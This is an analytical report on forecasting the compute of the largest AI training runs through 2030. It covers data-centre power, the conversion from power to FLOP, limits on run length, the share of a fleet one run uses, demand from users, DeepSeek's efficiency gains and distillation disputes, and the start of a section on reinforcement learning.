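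- **Longer runs.** Training time has grown about 1.4x a year, which together with larger sites would give 4.6x. Runs can't keep lengthening for long, though. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* warns that companies may have to stretch runs over several years if they don't build larger sites.
- **A larger share of the site.** A run on all of Abilene's GPUs could be about four times as large as GPT-6 Astra's without any new construction.
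- **Several sites for one run.** Connecting two campuses of equal size would double the available computing capacity once.
- **Lower numerical precision.** Training in 4-bit arithmetic could also give a one-off gain on chips that support it.

Even without these changes, the single-site trend would support the 2024 projection if it lasted another four years. Growth of 3.3x a year from Astra's level in December 2026 would be just enough to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

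### Do larger sites take longer?

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that the trend would not last, because AI companies' total computing capacity would soon grow more slowly. Their argument starts from investors' uncertainty about how much money a much larger model will make. Increasing compute a thousandfold would cost at least a thousand times as much, and a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. As an example, they cited the disbelief of investors and chip makers when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. They expected investors to expand perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the returns from each step before paying for the next.

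The steps also get slower as they get bigger, because each new scale of investment runs into a constraint that takes longer to overcome:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
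| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these figures, Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. Since investors wait for results before each step, the delays accumulate. OpenAI's stock of compute was then worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

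xAI's two sites fit the estimate closely. Colossus 2 reached 11 times the original Colossus's initial capacity in June 2026, after 472 days of construction instead of 122. The extra time comes to 350 days, or almost exactly a year for a tenfold increase. This is only one pair of sites from one unusually fast builder, and it doesn't include the time for planning or for training a model, both of which Edelman and Ho count as part of the lead time.

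Other evidence suggests that they overestimated how long the largest sites take. In 2025 they cited a completion date of late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI now gives a date of January 2028, about two years earlier. They expected sites in a lower cost range than Colossus 2 to take two to three years, but Colossus 2 had taken about 1.3 years by June 2026, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion. Abilene, which cost $31.2 billion, took about as long as they expected.

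The satellite monitoring company SynMax reviewed 138 US data centre projects due to open in 2025 and found that size and construction time were becoming less closely linked. It concluded that construction methods mattered more than which company was building. But the projects averaged only 65 MW each (9 GW in total), so its findings may not apply to gigawatt sites.

Companies can also pay to shorten some delays. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that power generation makes up only about 7% of the cost of a data centre. Paying twice as much for generators to get them sooner would therefore raise the total cost by only about 7%. Edelman and Ho acknowledged that enough money or political will could shorten lead times, and that developers can apply for permits before they have funding. They put the size of the effect at 8 months per tenfold increase but said it might be only 4.

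The claim that investors wait for results before expanding has held up worst. Large sites open in phases, and Colossus 2 had chips running less than eight months after land clearing began. SpaceX was renting out part of the site while still building the rest, so it could learn what customers would pay before the site was finished. OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed to gigawatts of future capacity well before seeing the results from their current sites. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, with no sign of the predicted slowdown.

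Nobody has yet tested the longest lead time in the table, the four to five years for a new chip factory. If the argument proves right before 2030, the reason will probably be chip production rather than data centre construction.

### Reaching 6 GW by 2030

SpaceX has proposed a campus large enough for the run in the 2024 projection. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that on 27 November Musk named a planned Arizona site of up to 6 GW Colossus 3. The county had not approved the site, and the state's attorney general had asked officials to delay their 9 December vote. Gas turbines may supply power until the grid can supply enough.

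The 2024 projection assumed a run of about seven months, so a site would have to be complete by the end of May 2030 for the run to finish that year. If SpaceX started building Colossus 3 in January 2027 and opened the first 240 MW after eight months, as it did at Colossus 2, it would then have to add about 145 MW of IT power a month to reach 5 GW in time. Colossus 2 added about 77 MW a month between October 2025 and November 2026.

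Knuhtsen and colleagues think SpaceX can build that fast. They expect Colossus 2 to add nearly 2 GW in just under a year, or more than 150 MW a month, although part of that may be cooling and other overhead. They also think SpaceX could carry out its plan to add about 13 GW across all its sites in 2027. By November 2026 they had identified more than 9 GW of that, of which 3.6 GW was under construction. They acknowledge that SpaceX often finds the power supply for a site only after construction has begun.

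Past trends give a wide range for the largest site's IT power in mid-2030. If the power record kept growing 2.3x a year, the site would have about 23 GW, nearly four times the size of Colossus 3. At the slower rate of 1.5x a year, it would have about 5 GW, just enough for the run if the owner used the whole site to train one model.

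## From gigawatts to the compute of one training run

Forecasters convert power into training compute by multiplying a few numbers. A 5 GW site could carry out the run in the 2024 projection only if its chips did enough work per watt, the run lasted about seven months and the owner used the whole site for it. Specifications and rack measurements give most of the hardware numbers to within a factor of two, but run length and the share of the fleet used are much harder to estimate.

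### The conversion for one gigawatt

The table works through the conversion for a campus of Nvidia Blackwell chips, using Nesov's figures for the hardware.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total site power | Starting point | 1.2 GW |
| IT power | ÷ 1.2 for cooling and other overhead | 1 GW |
| Chips | × 800,000 compute dies per GW | 800,000 compute dies |
| Peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic | × 2.5e15 FLOP/s per die | 2e21 FLOP/s |
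| Speed achieved | × 40% utilisation | 8e20 FLOP/s |
| Training compute | × 7.9e6 seconds (three months) | 6.3e27 FLOP |

Chip makers cut each silicon wafer into small rectangles called dies. A compute die does the arithmetic, unlike the memory dies packaged beside it. An H100 has one compute die and a Blackwell GPU has two, so 800,000 compute dies make 400,000 Blackwell GPUs.

The number of dies per gigawatt depends on how much power a rack draws. A Grace Blackwell rack holds 144 compute dies and draws 140 to 180 kW, and networking between racks may add another 10%. That gives 730,000 to 930,000 dies per gigawatt. OpenAI's Abilene campus has room for about 800,000 dies on an estimated 824 MW of IT power, or about 970,000 per gigawatt, so the figure in the table may be slightly low.

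The result, usually rounded to 6e27 FLOP, is about four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It changes in proportion to each input, so it falls to 4.7e27 with 30% utilisation and rises to 7.9e27 with 50%. If the 1 GW is total site power instead of IT power, the result is 5.3e27 at an efficient site and 4.5e27 at one with 40% overhead.

The choice of chip and precision makes a larger difference. The next table gives the compute from 1 GW of IT power over three months, again at 40% utilisation.

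| Chip | Compute dies per GW | Training in 16-bit (FLOP) | Training in 8-bit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 670,000 | 2.1e27 | 4.2e27 |
| Blackwell | 800,000 | 3.2e27 | 6.3e27 |
| Rubin | 580,000 | 3.6e27 | 1.6e28 |

The 2024 projection requires about 1.7e28 FLOP from each gigawatt of IT power every three months. Rubin, which Nvidia was beginning to ship in late 2026, would nearly provide that, so the efficiency assumption looks sound, although almost all of Rubin's advantage over Blackwell is in 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit, a gigawatt of Rubin chips is only about 15% faster than a gigawatt of Blackwell. The fleets of 2030 will also contain many older chips. A run of 2e29 FLOP lasting seven months would take a little over 5 GW of Rubin chips or about 13 GW of Blackwell.

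### How long a run can last

Nesov assumes that each year's largest models train for three months, about as long as GPT-4 did, but recent runs may have been longer. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest when they came out, and found that training time had grown 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. On that trend, a leading model released in September 2026 would have trained for about seven months. If Astra trained for that long, it used about 3.7e27 FLOP instead of 1.6e27.

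Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and better methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, modelled this choice for a developer with a fixed deadline. Starting earlier gives the run more time, and starting later gives it more useful computation per dollar. The best length is:

longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of algorithms)

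The growth rates are natural logarithms of the annual improvement. Epoch AI now estimates that computation per dollar improves 1.35x a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by 3x a year. The logarithms are 0.30 and 1.10, which add up to 1.40, so the limit is 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

For example, at these rates, waiting a month makes each dollar of training about 12% more productive. A developer with a year until its deadline should wait, because it would lose only 8% of its training time. With six months left, it would lose 17%, so it should already have started. The gain and the loss balance with between eight and nine months left.

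Sevilla and colleagues also considered a developer whose budget grows over time, which gives it another reason to wait. In May 2026 they added the case of a developer that adds new chips during a run but cannot change its algorithms. The last column below shows the results of their formulas with the newer estimates of progress and spending on training that grows 2.5x a year.

| What the developer takes into account | Limit at 2022 rates | Limit at newer rates |
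|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Better hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years | 8.6 months |
| Better hardware and algorithms, growing budget, chips fixed at the start | 6.5 months | 5.2 months |
| Better hardware and algorithms, growing budget, chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 6.8 months |

Nine months is therefore a rough limit. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, with most of the uncertainty coming from algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved only 2x a year, year-long runs would make sense, but at 6x a year the limit would be under six months. A developer that could adopt better methods partway through a run would also have less reason to delay starting it.

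Shorter runs have several practical advantages. Hardware failures and bugs can force a developer to discard work, and a longer run commits more money to one plan. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer renting a small part of a cloud company's capacity does best to wait, then train briefly on many more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, but their largest runs need more capacity than they can rent at short notice.

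The model assumes smooth progress, but new chips arrive a year or more apart, so a delay of a few months may not bring a better chip. This weakens the argument only slightly at the newer rates, because better algorithms account for nearly four-fifths of the combined growth rate.

On the current trend, training time reaches the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training compute has grown 5x a year and training time 1.4x, compute per unit of training time has grown about 3.6x a year, and total training compute would grow at that rate once runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs. The growth rates since 2020 imply a smaller share, about a fifth on a logarithmic scale.

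Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or training across more sites. Longer runs can also help, but only once. If Astra trained for three months, extending a similar run to nine would triple its compute. Reaching 2e29 FLOP from Astra's estimated 1.6e27 takes a 125-fold increase, so the remaining factor of 42 would have to come from chips, or about 2.5x a year until the end of 2030. If Astra's run already lasted seven months, developers have already used most of the gain from longer runs.

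### What share of its fleet a company uses

The most disputed input is the share of a company's fleet that one run uses. In the 2024 projection, the largest company has 33% of AI capacity and uses 80% of it for one run. The run therefore gets 26% of the total, or about 8 GW of the 30 GW that Epoch AI expected American data centres to have for AI in 2030. Nesov assumes that a run uses roughly a quarter to a third of a company's fleet. If that range replaces the 80% and nothing else changes, the run's power falls to between 2.5 and 3.3 GW and its compute to about 1e29 FLOP.

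Spending records at first seem to point to an even lower share. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of OpenAI's accounts that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and $1.8 billion on serving users. It estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video generator Sora, made up about 10% of the $5 billion. OpenAI spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

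Two smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of their models. Final runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. A company that follows others can copy what worked, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai does not, and both estimates have wide error bars.

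These percentages understate the final runs' share of actual computation. Denain and Wu note that chips are less busy during experiments because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. A dollar spent on a final run therefore buys more FLOP than a dollar spent on experiments.

They are also annual averages, while fleet share is the fraction of chips a run occupies at one time. A run that takes a quarter of a fleet for three months uses about 6% of a year's compute. OpenAI's final runs took about 7% of its total compute spending in 2024, which is compatible with Nesov's assumption. The 2024 projection's assumption is harder to reconcile with past spending. Using 80% of a fleet for seven months would take nearly half of a year's compute for one model, leaving little for experiments or users.

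A better test is to compare the chips in a run with the developer's fleet at the time.

| Run | Chips used (H100-equivalents) | Developer's fleet | Fleet share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,000 | 150,000–600,000 | 3–11% |
| GPT-4.5 (trained in 2024) | 40,000–100,000 | About 200,000 | 20–50% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 100,000 | About 200,000 | About 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | At least 250,000 | 1.7–3.5 million | About 7–14% |

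Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training probably ran from May to September 2024. The fleet figure is interpolated from OpenAI's capacity at the start and end of that year, and the middle of the range for the number of chips in the run gives a share of about 30% of the fleet. OpenAI's spending suggests a lower share, around 18%. At $2.12 per H100-hour, the middle of the price range that Epoch AI used, OpenAI's 2024 compute spending would have been enough to rent about 360,000 H100s all year.

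The Grok 4 figure assumes the run lasted 102 days, but xAI could have used more of its chips for a shorter time or fewer for longer. xAI had far fewer users to serve than OpenAI, which probably made it easier to give half its chips to one model.

Astra used a small share of OpenAI's fleet even though it was the company's largest run. The lower end of the range assumes that the fleet kept growing fourfold a year until mid-2026, and the upper end uses its size at the end of 2025. OpenAI said only that Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs, so the true share could be higher. But Astra would have needed about 170,000 GPUs to reach a quarter of even the smaller, end-of-2025 fleet.

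The assumption that one company will hold 33% of AI capacity also looks high so far. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of all AI chips, but probably less than half of its capacity went to Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

A company could still use a much larger share of its fleet for one run in 2030 if it expects a very large model to be worth delaying other work. But a forecast based on past runs should use 10–30% and treat 80% as an upper limit on what a company could choose. At 10–30%, a 6 GW run would require a fleet of 20 to 60 GW, compared with 7.5 GW at the projection's 80%.

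### Whether serving users crowds out training

A chip that is answering users' requests can't be used for training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10x a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing 3.4x.

Epoch AI estimated supply by assuming that every Grace Blackwell chip sold by the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on its index. Those chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second for requests of about 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000, because the model has to process and store much more text for each answer. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. There was plenty of capacity for short requests, but demand from AI agents working through long documents or large codebases could already exceed supply.

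The demand estimate is much less certain than the supply estimate. It relies on total tokens processed by Google and by all providers, and a token from a small model takes far less computation than one from a large model. If users are moving to smaller models, demand for computation is growing more slowly than the number of tokens. Supply may also be growing faster than Epoch AI estimated in May. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that capacity for agents' requests had grown 4.6x in a year, though raw computing capacity had grown only 2.6x. Even so, if demand grows 10x a year, it would roughly double relative to supply every year.

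Serving users appears to be taking compute away from training. Research and training made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, which makes training more expensive too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects that year and still would not have enough compute to meet demand.

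SpaceX is the clearest case of a developer giving up chips it could have trained on. Anthropic pays SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of the original Colossus, which was about half of SpaceX's fleet at the end of 2025. That income is certain, unlike the return on a larger Grok model.

Competition for users can also lead a company to train a model with less compute than its chips allow. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because a larger run would have taken longer and the company was under pressure to release a new model.

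But serving users also brings in money to buy more chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Less than a third of that spending went to serving customers, and most went to research and development (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic therefore earned more than five dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. This ratio may be overstated, because cloud companies also run Anthropic's models on chips that the spending figure may not include.

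Anthropic also protected its research from customer demand when capacity was short. It cut users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, even though most of its compute spending was going to research.

Anthropic could not pay for its planned expansion with investors' money alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counted roughly $800 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's October filing, against $131 billion on hand. Most of the difference has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers to keep paying. Without users, Anthropic would have far less compute in 2030, and its largest training run would be far smaller.

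So far, serving users has funded more training compute than it has displaced. If OpenAI's fleet grew fourfold in 2025 while the share used for research fell from three-quarters to a half, its research capacity still grew about 2.7x. A forecast should therefore pair a larger fleet with a lower fleet share. Applying an 80% share from a time when companies had fewer users to the large fleets that revenue has paid for would count the revenue from the added users but ignore the compute needed to serve them.

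This could change if chip makers cannot expand production as quickly as revenue grows. More revenue would then mostly raise chip prices, and each chip used for training would cost the company more in lost sales.

### Common errors in the conversion

- Mixing numerical precisions. Specifications for newer chips often lead with 4-bit speed, which on Blackwell is twice the 8-bit speed.
- Counting site power as chip power. Dividing 1 GW of site power by an H100's own 700 watts gives 1.4 million chips, when the site has room for about 590,000.
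- Confusing GPUs with compute dies. Multiplying Abilene's 400,000 GPUs by the speed of one die would halve the result.
- Treating average electricity use as capacity. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, nearly twice their average draw. A forecast of annual electricity consumption can therefore make the available capacity look half as large as it is.
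- Giving a whole campus to one run. Assuming that Astra used all of Abilene would overstate its compute about fourfold.

Errors in the inputs compound because the inputs are multiplied together. Someone who divided site power by the power of the chip alone, used 4-bit speeds for an 8-bit run, and assumed that a run using a quarter of the campus used all of it would overestimate the run's compute about 19-fold.

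## What DeepSeek's efficiency results changed in the forecasts

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B using less than a tenth of the training compute. Its reasoning model R1, released on 20 January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% in response. If good models needed so little compute, a training run of 2e29 FLOP might be unnecessary.

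### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took about 3.3e24 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost $5.576 million.

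Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found DeepSeek's figures plausible, although some observers suspected that the company had understated the cost. DeepSeek reported that 2,048 chips took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, or 55 days for the full dataset. To perform 3.3e24 FLOP in that time, the chips needed to reach only about 23% of their peak 8-bit speed. Outsiders can check the model's size because DeepSeek published the model, but they have to trust the reported number of tokens.

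The $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes earlier research, experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. If so, training V3 occupied about 4% of DeepSeek's chips, similar to Llama's share of Meta's. The $5.6 million should be compared with the $490 million that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4's chip time. Comparing it with the price of a data centre makes DeepSeek's training look far more economical than it was.

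Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1, mostly through reinforcement learning, added only about $1 million to the cost. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* reported DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000, using 512 H800s, and compared it with Amodei's 2024 projection that a single model might eventually cost $100 billion to build. But the $294,000 excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on.

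### Where the savings came from

Most of the saving in operations comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. In nearly every layer, a routing step picks 8 of 256 small subnetworks, or "experts", for each token, and one more expert handles every token. The 18-fold gap between total and active parameters overstates this saving, because a smaller model that uses all its parameters for every token could also match V3.

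Sparsity also leaves chips idle, because the experts are spread over many chips and each token's data has to travel to the ones holding the experts it needs. Epoch AI calculated that one leg of this transfer could take 11 days over the slower links in DeepSeek's cluster, and that all the legs together could easily take longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided much of the delay by moving data while the chips were calculating and by steering tokens towards experts on nearby chips, but its utilisation was still below the 30–50% typical of large runs.

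The second technique compresses the key-value cache, the intermediate results a model stores for earlier text so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. DeepSeek had introduced the method with V2 in mid-2024. It frees memory for longer texts or more users but adds arithmetic. In V3, relating tokens to one another takes as much computation as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. The technique therefore reduces the cost of serving V3 more than the cost of training it.

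DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed. In DeepSeek's tests, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. Using 8-bit numbers saves chip time and money but doesn't reduce the number of operations. The 2024 projection already included this gain, so adding it again would count it twice.

### A break or the usual trend

Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance falls by a factor of about three each year. Whether DeepSeek-V3 beat that trend depends on the model chosen for comparison.

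| Earlier model | Months before V3 | Its compute relative to V3's | Saving expected at 3x a year | V3's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | 6x | 6.8x | Better |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 3–12x | 1.7x | Somewhat worse |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 12x | 1.6x | Similar or better |

V3's apparent gain over Llama, several years of progress in five months, is overstated because Llama was a poor marker of the state of the art. Epoch AI points out that the Llama 3 series lacked many of V3's design improvements, and even Llama 3 70B did much worse on benchmarks despite using about twice V3's compute.

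Amodei compared V3 with the best American models. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance was falling about 4x a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper within a year. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, by his estimate roughly a factor of two in compute, so a model about eight times cheaper than its American rivals would have been normal. Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and V3 was at least eight times cheaper only if Sonnet cost at least about $45 million.

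Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, and the factor of two was a guess. But Epoch AI, which is outside the industry, reached a similar conclusion, placing DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency. V3's efficiency was probably close to the industry's trend. The model surprised people because a Chinese company had published the recipe, and because American laboratories had kept their own gains private.

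The rate of algorithmic progress is poorly measured, so a break in the trend is hard to detect. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, found 16x to 60x a year for 2023–2025. It tracked the models that reached each level of performance with the least compute, so it measures how little compute a follower needs to catch up. By contrast, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes claims of rapid exponential gains. It cites nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 at 1/600 of the cost. That is a gain of 2.5x a year over about seven years, and part of it comes from cheaper hardware.

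### Two predictions about demand

Many commentators in early 2025 concluded that AI companies would buy fewer chips, because a cluster of 100,000 looks wasteful if a strong model can be trained on 2,048 in two months. That conclusion holds only if developers will stop once their models reach a particular quality.

Amodei expected developers to put any savings into better models rather than spend less, because they want the best model they can afford. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource raises total consumption because people find more uses for it.

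Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* supported the prediction but disputed the analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use, and better fuel economy in cars has mostly just lowered costs. In the United States, computing's share of the economy grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then shrank after the dot-com crash even though computers kept getting cheaper. Efficiency's effect on AI spending depends on whether better AI keeps opening up valuable new uses. If nearly everyone who wants a chatbot already has one, halving the cost of running it mostly halves spending. But if the next model can do work that companies now pay people to do, cheaper training makes a larger run more attractive.

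There is also a technical reason to expect efficiency and scale to increase together. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study from MIT FutureTech, found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining came from methods that help more as runs get larger. In its experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3e16. Epoch AI expects V3's main design changes to keep helping at the largest scales. The MIT experiments stopped at about 1e18 FLOP, though, and the 2030 projection is some 200 billion times larger, so they provide little evidence of the size of the gain at that scale.

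Spending rose in 2025 and 2026, as Amodei predicted. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending has grown about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x, while the largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital spending in 2026. The prediction that giant clusters would become unnecessary was wrong for these two years. However, growing revenue and competition might have driven spending up even without the efficiency gains.

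The record size of a single training run is less clear evidence. It kept rising after DeepSeek's releases, but more slowly than before. Companies bought more chips but used a smaller share of them for their largest run. A forecast of slower growth in the size of individual runs, but not of lower spending, would have been fairly accurate.

DeepSeek used its savings to train a larger model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, released in April 2026, which has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training took about 1e25 FLOP, three times the compute used for V3, which came out 16 months earlier.

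### What 2e29 FLOP would buy

Better training methods improve the model that a given amount of computation produces, but they barely change the 2024 projection's limits on power and chips. Apart from differences in utilisation, a gigawatt of chips performs the same number of operations per second whether the model is sparse or dense.

Forecasters describe this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. The table applies three rates of efficiency improvement from 2024 to 2030.

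| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over six years | 2e29 FLOP in 2030 is worth, in 2024 terms | FLOP needed in 2030 to match 2e29 with 2024 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 64x | 1.3e31 | 3.1e27 |
| 3x | 729x | 1.5e32 | 2.7e26 |
| 10x | 1,000,000x | 2e35 | 2e23 |

If efficiency improves 3x a year, a developer in 2030 could use less compute than Grok 3 did to match the model that the 2024 projection might have suggested. A forecast of capabilities that ignores efficiency will therefore be far too low, even if its FLOP figure is right. The last row implies that a run smaller than GPT-3's would be enough, which is a reason not to compound the fastest estimates for long. Measured efficiency gains also depend partly on growing scale, so multiplying them by the growth in compute can count some progress twice.

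Efficiency can still change the number of FLOP indirectly, by affecting how much investors will pay and how long a run is worthwhile. Faster progress shortens the longest worthwhile run, from 8.6 months at 3x a year to 4.6 months at 10x. Cutting the projected run from seven months to 4.6 on the same chips would reduce the projection from 2e29 to about 1.3e29 FLOP, which is modest compared with the uncertainty about fleet share.

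### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek's efficiency gains continued after V3. In September 2026 it released V4.1-Flash, which activates up to 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.3e24 FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that before post-training the model was about as good as V4-Pro at knowledge, reasoning and coding. V4-Pro had come out five months earlier and used more than twice as much compute, so the compute needed for similar results fell at a rate of about 7x a year. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and it credits better data as well as the model's design.

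Much of the progress since V3 has reduced the memory and computation needed to run models. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache memory as V3.2, the previous version, and 27% as many operations per new token. V4.1-Flash's cache uses 1/437 as much memory per token as that of DeepSeek's first model. These savings let a company serve more users with the same chips, which could free some chips for training or attract more users.

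DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. Nesov's estimate for Mythos, which appeared in the same month, is about 130 times V4-Pro's compute. If that much extra compute gave only a few months' lead, few companies would pay for a 2e29 FLOP training run. But DeepSeek based its estimate of the gap on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose compute is unknown, and on reasoning benchmarks, where a smaller model can compensate by thinking longer. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash still lags much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

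### The dispute over distillation

DeepSeek may also have saved compute through distillation, by training its models on the outputs of its rivals' models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. In January 2025, media outlets reported that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that V3's web data could contain text written by other AI models.

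The accusations became more specific in February 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The law and policy journal Just Security concluded that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

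Distillation appears to explain only part of DeepSeek's results. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, far too few to replace pretraining on trillions of tokens. These exchanges could matter more in post-training. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, and Epoch AI noted that a limited number of worked examples can turn a good base model into a competent reasoner. The sparse design and the compressed cache do not depend on another company's outputs, and any developer can test both using the published models and methods.

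For the largest run of 2030, it matters whether DeepSeek saved more through engineering or through distillation. The leading developers can adopt its engineering and get more from each FLOP, but they can't distil a model stronger than any that exists, so someone still has to pay to train the first model at each new level of capability.

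## What the shift to reinforcement learning changed in the forecasts

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, a month after Epoch AI published its projection for 2030. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Before o1, according to Epoch AI, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, so forecasters could safely ignore post-training. The 2024 projection left it out.

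The trend in training compute did not predict o1. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to a new training method rather than to much more compute. After o1, power and chip supply allowed training runs as large as before, but developers had less reason to do the largest run they could, because they now had a cheaper way to improve a model than a tenfold larger pretraining run.

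### What happens in an RL step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical reinforcement learning setup, used at Meta to train models on maths problems. In each step, the model receives 48 problems and writes 16 attempts at each, with each attempt up to about 14,000 tokens long. A program scores the attempts by checking the final answers. The training software then compares each score with the average for that problem and adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem.

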